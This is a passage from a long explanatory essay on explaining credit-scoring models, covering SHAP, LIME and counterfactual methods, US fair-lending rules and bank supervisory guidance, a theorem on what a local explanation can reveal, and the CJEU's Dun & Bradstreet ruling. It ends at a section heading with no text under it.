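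Another version of SHAP fills in missing inputs only with values that are plausible given the inputs already in place. This avoids impossible applicants but can attribute part of the score to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a lender records how long people have lived at their address but leaves this out of the model. If people who move often tend to miss more payments, then knowing that someone has just moved raises their expected risk score, and SHAP attributes part of the score to the move. Regulation B doesn't allow the lender to list the move as a reason for refusal, because the model never scored it.

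The stated reasons also depend on how the lender groups the model's inputs. A model with hundreds of inputs may have many that record nearly the same thing. If five measures of late payment each add 0.15 to an applicant's log-odds and total debt adds 0.3, total debt contributes the most of any single input. Grouped together, the late-payment measures add 0.75 and become the principal reason. The lender has to choose the groups, and there is often more than one sensible choice. Duke's FICO model avoids some of this discretion because its ten subscales are part of the model.

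FinRegLab, the research centre behind the study of credit approvals, tested such tools with Laura Blattner, Jann Spiess and colleagues at Stanford in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They used credit-card default models of varying complexity, including logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks. Seven companies applied their own explanation software, and the researchers added open-source methods, including SHAP and LIME. One question was whether the tools could find the inputs behind a particular refusal. To check this, the researchers changed the inputs a tool had named and observed how the model's prediction responded.

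Some of the tools identified inputs that mattered to the model, but different tools could name different inputs for the same applicant and model, and no tool was best at everything. The results also depended on which software people chose and how they set it up. A lender therefore can't assume that a list of reasons is accurate just because a well-known method produced it. It would need to run similar checks on its own model, which a refused applicant has no way of doing.

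As the fictional loan shows, two correct calculations can rank the same inputs differently when they use different comparison groups, so disagreement between tools doesn't prove that one is wrong. "The principal reason" is therefore partly the lender's choice, and a lender could be tempted to choose the method that gives the least awkward answer.

### Reasons that a person can act on

Cheon, Wernerfelt, Friedler and Ustun (2025) propose a different measure in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. They object to the common practice of listing the inputs with the largest SHAP or LIME values, because these lists can name inputs that wouldn't change the outcome and can give reasons to people who couldn't reverse their outcome through any available change. They call this giving reasons without recourse.

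Their responsiveness score for an input is the chance that a change to it, drawn from the changes open to that person, would produce the desired decision:

responsiveness = (available changes that reverse the decision) / (all available changes)

Suppose the refused applicant could lower the debt ratio to any whole number from 0% to 33%. Of these 34 options, the 17 from 0% to 16% would lead to approval, so debt has a score of 50%. If the record of the missed payment is accurate, the applicant cannot change it, so its score is zero. A notice based on responsiveness would list debt but not missed payments, the reverse of the first SHAP ranking.

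The score depends heavily on which changes count as available. If the applicant could realistically pay off no more than 10 points of debt within a year, the options would run from 24% to 33%. None would be low enough, so debt would also score zero, and the lender would know that it had no useful single change to suggest. SHAP would still produce 0.2 and 0.4, which would not reveal this.

Cheon and colleagues tested standard attribution methods on lending datasets, including the FICO home-equity data. The methods often highlighted inputs that applicants couldn't use to change the decision, and some applicants had no way to change their prediction at all. This undermines the hope that people can learn how to get approved from a list of principal reasons, though it doesn't make the attributions false, because SHAP was never designed to find ways to reverse a decision.

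Replacing one list with the other would also lose information. Regulation B requires lenders to state the factors behind the decision, and the missed payment was one of them. If the bank had recorded it by mistake, a notice that mentioned only debt would hide the error. A lender could give both lists, clearly labelled.

Looking at one input at a time can also miss a route to approval that needs two changes, such as correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment and lowering the debt ratio. Counterfactual methods, which matter in the Austrian phone-contract case, search for such combinations. A better attribution method wouldn't remove the limits that a 2025 theorem sets on what explaining one decision can reveal.

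### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. The 2022 circular stated that a lender can't use an algorithm that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. This position is close to Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes are unreliable, but the bureau did not ban black boxes.

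In the 2023 circular, the bureau warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the sample form when it didn't reflect the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the *Withdrawn Guidance* list on its website. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day. NCLC (2025) explains that the bureau's new leadership objected to guidance in general, which it saw as a burden on companies, and didn't criticise the reasoning of any particular document. The leadership presented the withdrawal as a pause for review and said it didn't intend to prioritise enforcing the documents in the meantime.

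The duty didn't change. The circulars only interpreted the law, and the act, Regulation B and the official interpretations all remained in force. A lender that relies on SHAP therefore still needs reasons that accurately describe what its model scored. But it no longer has an official statement of how that requirement applies to a model nobody can interpret, and the bureau is much less likely to check. NCLC points out that courts can still find the circulars' analysis persuasive, since they must decide for themselves how best to read the law.

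### The end of the effects test

In April 2026 the bureau changed Regulation B. Until then, a lending practice could violate the regulation even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate, under a doctrine called disparate impact or the effects test. If a seemingly neutral policy harmed a protected group more than others, the lender had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need that no less unequal method could reasonably meet.

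NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes and criticises the new text of the regulation, which states that the act includes no such test. The bureau argued that the regulation had to match the wording of the statute. NCLC replies that regulators and courts had read the statute as including the test for 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times in that period without objecting. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

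Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, stresses that lenders still can't treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, or intentionally use a neutral input as a proxy to help or harm a group. State laws and the Fair Housing Act can still make lenders liable for unequal effects. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act covers loans secured by a home, including home equity lines like those in the FICO challenge. For credit cards and car loans, protection against unequal effects now depends largely on the state.

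Suppose an American card lender had the two models from Alcarva's southern European study. The logistic regression approves a disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. The adjusted neural network raises that ratio to 0.84 and also ranks risk better. Under the old test, refused applicants could have cited the neural network as a less unequal way to meet the same business need. The new text of Regulation B would instead require them to show that the lender meant to disadvantage them.

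The change particularly affects black-box models. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) reported that consumer and privacy groups worry that statistics on who gets loans may be the only way for outsiders to detect a problem, because lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets. Reasons for individual refusals can't replace those statistics. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and truthfully tells each of them that they had too much debt, the notices don't show how many belonged to each demographic group, or whether another model would have treated them differently.

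The bureau did not change the section of Regulation B on reasons for refusal. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an advocacy group, has asked a federal court to strike down the new rule, though NCLC reports that the suit didn't seek to suspend it in the meantime. In a response to House Democrats, NFHA (2026) also argued for a right to explanations of automated decisions and for compulsory testing of the systems that make them. Such testing would address the gap that individual explanations leave.

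### How bank supervisors treat complex models

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want to know whether a bank understands its own models well enough to avoid losing money on them. Their main reference was SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The agencies' guidance mentions interpretability once, as an option for validating a model. A bank should check that the model's design is sound, which for some models can mean studying the underlying theory. For others, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank with boosted trees could inspect SHAP values or compare the trees' predictions with those of an additive model. With the comparison, it could validate the model without explaining any of its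 decisions, but it would still have to give every refused applicant a reason under Regulation B.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They recommend comparing predictions with real outcomes and having independent experts challenge a model. They note that risk rises with a model's complexity, which gives banks a reason to prefer simple models but doesn't require them to use them.

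The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which partly explains why it differs from consumer law. The fictional lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it lent to 100 people like the refused applicant, 38 would default and cost it 152 units, while the other 62 would earn it 62, so refusing them all is sound risk management. The refusals hurt the lender less than they hurt the 62 people who would have repaid, and a supervisor concerned with the lender's losses has little reason to ask what those people were told.

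SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and machine learning but not generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) follows a recent executive order in using "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, but according to a footnote it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so a lender's boosted trees still fall chiefly under the April guidance.

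The OCC tells examiners to focus on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated a system is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a system that refuses loans could deserve closer attention than one that summarises applications, even if both use the same model.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework, which includes explainability among the factors a bank could use to classify a system's risk. Super intelligence doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but its opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

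### The argument over flexibility

Banks wanted this latitude, and the American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article argues that SR 11-7 suited predictable statistical models, but that applying it rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. It also warns that removing a framework without replacing it is risky, because examiners will keep asking questions and banks won't know what answers they expect.

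Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, wanted banks to decide for themselves how best to use new technology and thought AI could expand access to credit. FinRegLab's simulation of a cautious lender offers some support for her view on access, since XGBoost's approval rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than logistic regression's. This result is an argument for allowing complex models, but a weaker one against requiring good explanations of them, unless the requirement would force lenders back to the simpler model.

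Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the OCC's framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the OCC ignored the risk that a model would reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and left banks to judge how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, a Better Markets director, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal could call its processes credible.

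Better Markets slightly overstates its case in charging that the OCC ignored the problem, since the framework does mention explainability and the difficulty of explaining outcomes. Its objection that banks have so much discretion is stronger, because most of the framework describes what a bank "may" do. The group also called the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. In the framework's opening pages, the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and says that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet Morrison Foerster's summary includes a suggestion that the board may establish one.

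In a broader report a week earlier, Better Markets called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Existing law already provides much of that guarantee. Audits would add more, because an auditor with access to the model could check whether the stated reasons match the factors it scored and compare results across groups.

In July 2023, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor then in charge of its bank supervision, warned that a credit model's risks grow when the bank can't adequately understand how data and variables "inform the credit decisions", as ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. In November 2026 he warned that rent and employment records used as model inputs can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

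A lender might give "late rent payments" as a reason for refusing credit. That reason would be specific, and accurate if the model scored those payments. But the applicant could not tell from it whether rent history acts as a proxy for race, because checking that would take data on many borrowers. If the rent record came from a consumer reporting company and contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name that company, so the applicant knows where to look for a mistake.

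## A 2025 theorem on what explaining one decision can reveal

A refused applicant who receives a list of reasons will usually try to work out from it things like whether paying off some debt would help, or whether someone with slightly different figures would have got the loan. Both questions are about how the model treats cases other than the applicant's own. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine when an explanation of one decision can answer them. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it in November 2026. They prove that if the model could be arbitrarily complex, common types of explanation can't answer such questions with certainty, even if the lender is honest and the software works perfectly.

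Their results cover SHAP values, counterfactuals, anchors and gradients. Gradients are closely related to LIME.

### LIME and anchors

LIME, the surrogate method that fits a small linear model to altered copies of one case, gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, give the usual formula. The linear model g is the one that minimises

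Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where w(z) = exp(−d²/σ²)

Here z is a copy, f(z) is the black box's score for it, d is its distance from the applicant, σ is the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple. A copy at a distance of half σ has a weight of 0.78, and one at twice σ has a weight of 0.02.

The choice of σ can change the explanation. Suppose debt adds nothing to an applicant's log-odds up to a ratio of 20% and then adds 0.05 for each further point. For someone with a ratio of 22%, a very narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of 0.05. A wide one includes many copies from the flat part of the curve and gives a slope closer to 0.03. Each figure is correct for its own neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks, LIME approaches the gradient, the list of slopes at the applicant's exact position.

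An anchor is a rule that the applicant meets and that almost guarantees the decision. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the rule, and its precision is the share of those cases that get the same decision as the applicant. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants have at least one missed payment and the fictional lender refuses 270 of them. The rule "at least one missed payment" then has a coverage of 30% and a precision of 90%. The loan model refuses everyone who meets this rule and has a debt ratio above 17%, so adding the second condition raises the precision to 100% but lowers the coverage.

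### The definition of an informative explanation

The definition starts from the set F of all scoring functions that the applicant considers possible, such as all straight lines or all decision trees. An applicant who learns their own score can discard every function that would have given a different one, which leaves the set F_predict. An applicant who also receives an explanation can discard every function that doesn't fit it, which leaves F_explain.

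The explanation is informative if it rules out some combination of scores for other people. Formally, draw a random sample S of n cases and list every combination of scores that the functions in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough n,

P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

where F|S is the list of combinations for a set F, and ⊊ means that the list on the left is missing at least one combination from the list on the right.

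Suppose an applicant knows that the lender's log-odds are a straight-line function of the debt ratio and equal −0.5 at the applicant's own ratio of 34%. The log-odds at 20% could still be anything. If an explanation gives the slope as 0.05 per percentage point, the log-odds at 20% must be −1.2, so the explanation is informative. If the function could be any smooth curve, the slope at 34% would not determine the value at 20%, or even at 33%.

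This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation is informative if it restricts the model's predictions in even a tiny region. But ruling out a few functions may not restrict predictions. For example, a decision tree's score is constant inside each box, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the slope is zero at their position can rule out only the trees with a boundary between boxes exactly there. The remaining trees can still produce every combination of scores for other people, so the explanation is uninformative.

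### Which explanations are informative

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function with limited slopes that change gradually, or a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth, or an additive model whose curves are such trees | a tree with a known depth limit |
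| Anchor with a precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree with a known depth limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree with a known depth limit |

Every set of boosted trees has an equivalent single tree, so the results for trees matter for the models that many lenders use.

The result for additive models is surprising, because SHAP describes them accurately. For these models, an input's SHAP value is exactly the height of its curve at the applicant's value, measured from the curve's average. But that doesn't show the curve's height at other values, and a curve built from a tree of unlimited depth can jump anywhere. Someone who can see the whole curve, like the doctors who reviewed the pneumonia model, can read its height at any value.

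Two kinds of explanation remain informative for trees of any depth. An anchor with 100% precision guarantees the decision for everyone who meets its rule. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant than it is gets the same decision as the applicant. Software usually searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so applicants don't get this guarantee.

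### Two boundaries with the same explanation

The proof for counterfactuals is the easiest to follow. Suppose two lenders are assessing applicants who all have one missed payment. Lender A uses the fictional loan model and approves every debt ratio up to about 16%. Lender B's model approves only ratios between 9.5% and 10.5%. Both refuse an applicant with a ratio of 34%, and both can truthfully say they would have approved a ratio of 10%. If the applicant then pays off enough debt to reach 8%, lender A will approve the loan and lender B will refuse it.

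A complex model can contain small pockets like lender B's by accident, though nobody would design its boundary that way. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose decision changes when the case moves slightly away from the counterfactual.

The general proof extends this idea to any number of other applicants. For any combination of their scores that was possible before the explanation, a tree of unlimited depth can put each person in a separate tiny box with the chosen score. It can then use two more boxes to refuse the original applicant and approve the counterfactual. This tree fits the explanation, so the explanation does not rule out any of those combinations.

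A depth limit breaks this argument because the tree can run out of leaves. A tree of depth two has at most four leaves. Before the explanation, the applicant and three other people could all be refused with four different scores, one for each leaf. The counterfactual requires one leaf to be an approval, which rules out this combination.

The proof for SHAP works because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can score almost everyone else differently without changing that average or those scores.

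If one explanation is uninformative for a class of functions, so is any finite number of them, although for anchors this result requires rules that don't overlap. Even a thousand refused applicants who compared their letters couldn't be certain how the model would treat the next applicant. Zhong and colleagues warn that a competitor could rebuild a lender's model from enough explanations. This is consistent with the result, because a competitor needs only a good guess and can get one by assuming that the model is fairly regular. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could show that some functions are improbable.

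### What the theorem implies and what it leaves open

These explanations are informative only if the recipient already knows that the model is simple in some way. Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations include facts about the model's complexity or stability.

In the fictional loan model, for example, predicted risk never changes by more than 1.25 percentage points for each point of change in the debt ratio. At a ratio of 10% with one missed payment, the risk is 15.4%, which is 4.6 points below the lender's threshold. If the lender disclosed these figures, the applicant would know that any ratio within about 3.6 points of 10% was also safe. A guarantee of monotonicity, meaning that less debt can never make a decision worse, would be even simpler. It would make every ratio below 10% safe too, which rules out lender B's boundary. Many lenders already require monotonicity for other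 reasons, so they could offer this guarantee with little extra work.

The theorem is compatible with explanations being true, as the counterfactual of 10% was for both lenders. Explanations may also be useful to a developer who is looking for faults and can test each suspicion on the model. The theorem assumes that the lender computes and reports the explanation honestly, but other research has shown that explanations can make a biased model look acceptable.

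The definition also classifies explanations only as informative or not, which can make the positive results look stronger than they are. A tree with a known depth limit counts as simple however high that limit is. A hundred boosted trees of depth three are equivalent to one tree with a depth of at most 300, so a SHAP explanation of them is technically informative to anyone who knows this limit. But the proof relies on a sample of more than 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits, so no applicant could learn anything useful this way. Günther and colleagues accept that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful, and they name measuring the amount of information as a next step.

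### How often explanation methods disagree

Experiments show more about how explanations perform on real models. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

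The researchers then compared six methods on the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants, and on records of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS ratings. One of their measures is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. A stricter measure counts only inputs that also have the same rank. If one method lists debt, missed payments and age, and another lists missed payments, debt and age, they agree 100% on the first measure and 33% on the second.

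The methods often agreed on which inputs mattered but less often on how to rank them. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the credit data, perhaps because they have 20 inputs instead of seven. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, which fits the idea that complex models are harder to explain. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

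Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern in a model trained on 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but ranked only about seven in ten pairs of inputs in the same order. The researchers also report that income raised the predicted risk almost as often as it lowered it, and treat this as a sign of instability. It may not be, because SHAP compares each person with an average, so an input such as income should raise the predicted risk for roughly half of all applicants.

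Some disagreement between LIME and SHAP is equally harmless and arises because LIME reports slopes while SHAP reports contributions. In the fictional loan model, an applicant with an average debt ratio has a SHAP value of zero for debt, but the LIME slope is still 0.05. Debt would therefore come last in the SHAP list even though it affects the model's output.

The amount of disagreement also depends on the level of detail being compared. On the German Credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP had the same top ten inputs, while LIME shared only six of them. *XALIGN* (2026), which plots explanations for many applicants together, found that SHAP and LIME broadly agreed on how the size and length of a loan affected risk in the same data, but differed on which ranges mattered most. An analyst who wants the general pattern could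 use either method, but an applicant whose loan falls in one of those ranges might get different reasons from each.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare a lender from choosing between conflicting explanations. But agreement alone wouldn't make the explanations informative, since two methods can agree about one applicant's decision and still leave the rest of the decision boundary unknown.

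### Less stable explanations when defaults are rare

LIME creates its copies at random, so it may also give different results when run twice on the same applicant, as *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) pointed out. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs.

Patel mainly tested the effect of grouping one numerical input's values into bins while leaving the classifier unchanged. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but between 45% and 94% of cases kept their class and had a large change in their SHAP values. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. A lender that only lists its main reasons might therefore send the same letter, but one that reported the size of each contribution would not.

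Credit data pose a further problem because few borrowers default. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) were the first to study how this affects explanations, in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*. They found that SHAP and LIME became less stable as defaults grew rarer, according to Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), who extended the work to logistic regression and neural networks in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*.

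Ballegeer and colleagues used four public credit datasets. They drew training sets from each with default rates from 30% down to 1%, keeping the total number of borrowers the same. They repeated this 25 times at each rate, trained a new model each time, and explained its predictions for the same 300 applicants. To measure instability, they divided the standard deviation of each input's importance by its mean. For example, if an input's importance is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three runs, its instability is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33.

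Explanations were generally least stable at default rates of 1% and 3%, but on two datasets the SHAP ranking of inputs didn't become steadily less stable as defaults grew rarer. On the largest dataset, where 6.7% of borrowers actually defaulted, raising the rate to 25% or more also made the importance values less stable.

The models changed too, so these results don't show that SHAP and LIME themselves become less reliable. The smallest dataset has 1,000 borrowers, and the researchers kept 300 for testing. At a default rate of 1%, the 700 left for training include just seven defaulters. A model trained on a different seven each time will change, and a correct explanation should change with it. Logistic regression has the same problem, although anyone can read its weights. A large lender with the same default rate would have many more defaulters to train on, so its results might be more stable.

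The cause of unstable explanations may not matter to applicants. If a lender retrains its model every month, the same person could get different reasons for a decision in March and April even if their finances hadn't changed. Ballegeer and colleagues also found that explanations were less stable when a model weighted each error by its financial cost, an attractive way for lenders to train one.

Adding artificial examples of the rare class, a common remedy for unbalanced data, doesn't reliably make a model's explanations more stable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) tested this method on records of employees, 16.1% of whom had left their jobs. A random forest's F1 score rose from 0.172 to 0.333, but an index of how stable its explanations were fell from 0.943 to 0.770. On the German Credit data, the index for one type of boosted trees fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.955.

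### The reply from September 2026

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). Selbæk and Hammer reason that if explanations describe how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from them.

To do this with SHAP, they explain many training cases, sort the cases into about 20 bins by the value of one input, average that input's SHAP values in each bin, and join the averages into a curve. They repeat this for every input. To predict a new case, they read the height of each curve at that case's input value and add the heights to a constant. In the fictional loan model, SHAP values for debt would be −0.5 at a ratio of 20%, +0.2 at 34% and +0.7 at 44%. These points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.05, the same slope the model uses for debt.

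Selbæk and Hammer tested the method on 13 real datasets with four types of black box, including boosted trees and neural networks. The AUC figures in the table measure how well each method predicted actual outcomes on the classification datasets. R² measures how closely the rebuilt model matches the black box's predictions.

| Predictor | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, average of four types | 0.917 | – |
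| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The predictor built from SHAP was almost as accurate as the additive model and not far behind the black box. When the researchers shuffled the heights along each SHAP curve, R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, so the predictor's accuracy depended on what the explanations contained. LIME did worse partly because its penalty makes the effects too small. Rescaling its curves raised R² to 0.762.

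Selbæk and Hammer present this as evidence against Rudin's position. The additive model's AUC was 0.017 lower than the black box's, and someone using the black box with SHAP could see nearly as much as the additive model would have shown, without losing that accuracy. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, because accuracy is a poor guide to whether people can audit or contest a decision.

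The AUC figures make the explanations look more faithful than they are. A linear model reached 0.883 without any explanations, so a method can predict the outcomes well without closely matching the black box. R² is a better test of faithfulness, and the SHAP curves left about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions unexplained. Much of that variation probably comes from combinations of inputs, which separate curves can't show. An additive model has no such gap because its curves fully determine its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer left out the German Credit data because most of its columns have only two values and can't distinguish between the methods, so their results include no lending data.

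### Whether the two results conflict

The two results are compatible because Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can know for certain if the model could be anything in a very large class, while Selbæk and Hammer ask how well explanations describe ordinary trained models on average. Selbæk and Hammer average SHAP values within a bin and join the averages with straight lines, which assumes that people with similar values get similar treatment. By the theorem, a recipient needs to know about this kind of simplicity even when they have many explanations, since the result holds for any finite number. Selbæk and Hammer's tests suggest that the assumption was roughly true of the models they studied.

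Curves that fit well on average can still be wrong in ways that matter to individual applicants. If a lender's model had a narrow pocket of approvals like lender B's, the rebuilt curves would smooth it away. R² would hardly change if few applicants had ratios near 10%, but someone who relied on the curves to decide how much debt to pay off could be refused again.

Selbæk and Hammer could also check their curves against the black box on thousands of new cases. A lender or an auditor with access to the model can do the same, but an applicant who has only one letter can't. The lender could test its advice before sending it and share some of the results with the applicant. For example, it could run the model on every debt ratio from 0% to 10%, with the applicant's other details unchanged, and report whether the model would approve all of them.

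## A refused phone contract in Austria: the right to an explanation and counterfactuals

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer, identified in court documents as CK, as not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the company had arrived at this result, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The court's judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, sets out what a company has to tell someone in CK's position.

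CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit applies whether or not an employee took part in the decision.

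### Who has to explain a credit score

The phone operator made the decision, but another company calculated the score, an arrangement that a German case had already dealt with. SCHUFA, a private company, scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to list the inputs or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

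In the notation of the fictional loan model, SCHUFA calculated f(x) and the lender chose the threshold t. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain f(x), and the lender would have had that duty but could not have fulfilled it without the formula. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

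The ruling depends on that finding. If a loan officer weighs a score alongside other factors, the agency can still argue that its score did not determine the outcome. A refused applicant would struggle to prove otherwise, because only the lender knows how much weight the officer gave the score.

### CK's attempts to get an explanation

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough.

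The company disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it didn't have to. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court. The court also noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit, but the phone operator had relied on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of the score she had received would therefore not have explained the refusal.

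The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it gave each of her details, and the intervals within which different details get the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

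The expert's list amounts to a scorecard with CK's bins marked on it. CK could have used it to add up her score and see which details lowered it. But the Vienna court wasn't sure that the GDPR required this much disclosure. It asked the CJEU what counts as meaningful information, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains a trade secret or data about other people.

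### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Scholars had disputed for years whether this right existed, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's preamble. The court reasoned that people can't effectively use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

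A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must make clear which data the company used. Using a complex model doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The American consumer bureau took the same view in its 2022 circular, which it later withdrew.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. A lender whose model has a thousand boosted trees could not meet its duty by printing them all. But the court did not say that a formula is useless as a supplement. The fictional lender's formula fits on one line, and an applicant who received it with a plain explanation could check the explanation against the formula.

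The court also suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court might find it sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It didn't add that the person must be able to change those data. If Dun & Bradstreet used the details on the expert's list, it could have told CK that she would have got the contract had she been ten years older or lived in another district. This would have given her no recourse, though it might have given her grounds for complaint.

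The right to verify an explanation is weaker than the expert had proposed, because the court did not adopt the expert's list. CK can see and check the data the company holds about her. If the real assessment differed from the one she received, she can get the real one, and the company must explain the difference. But nobody can recalculate a score from a short account in plain language, so in practice someone who doubts the account needs an authority or a court to investigate it.

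A company also can't decide on its own to withhold an explanation because it thinks it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had ruled out access in general when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow this because the interests must be weighed case by case. Under a similar procedure in New York, a court could have checked how much weight COMPAS gave to the wrong answer on Glenn Rodriguez's form, even if Rodriguez never saw the formula.

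### Searching for the nearest approval

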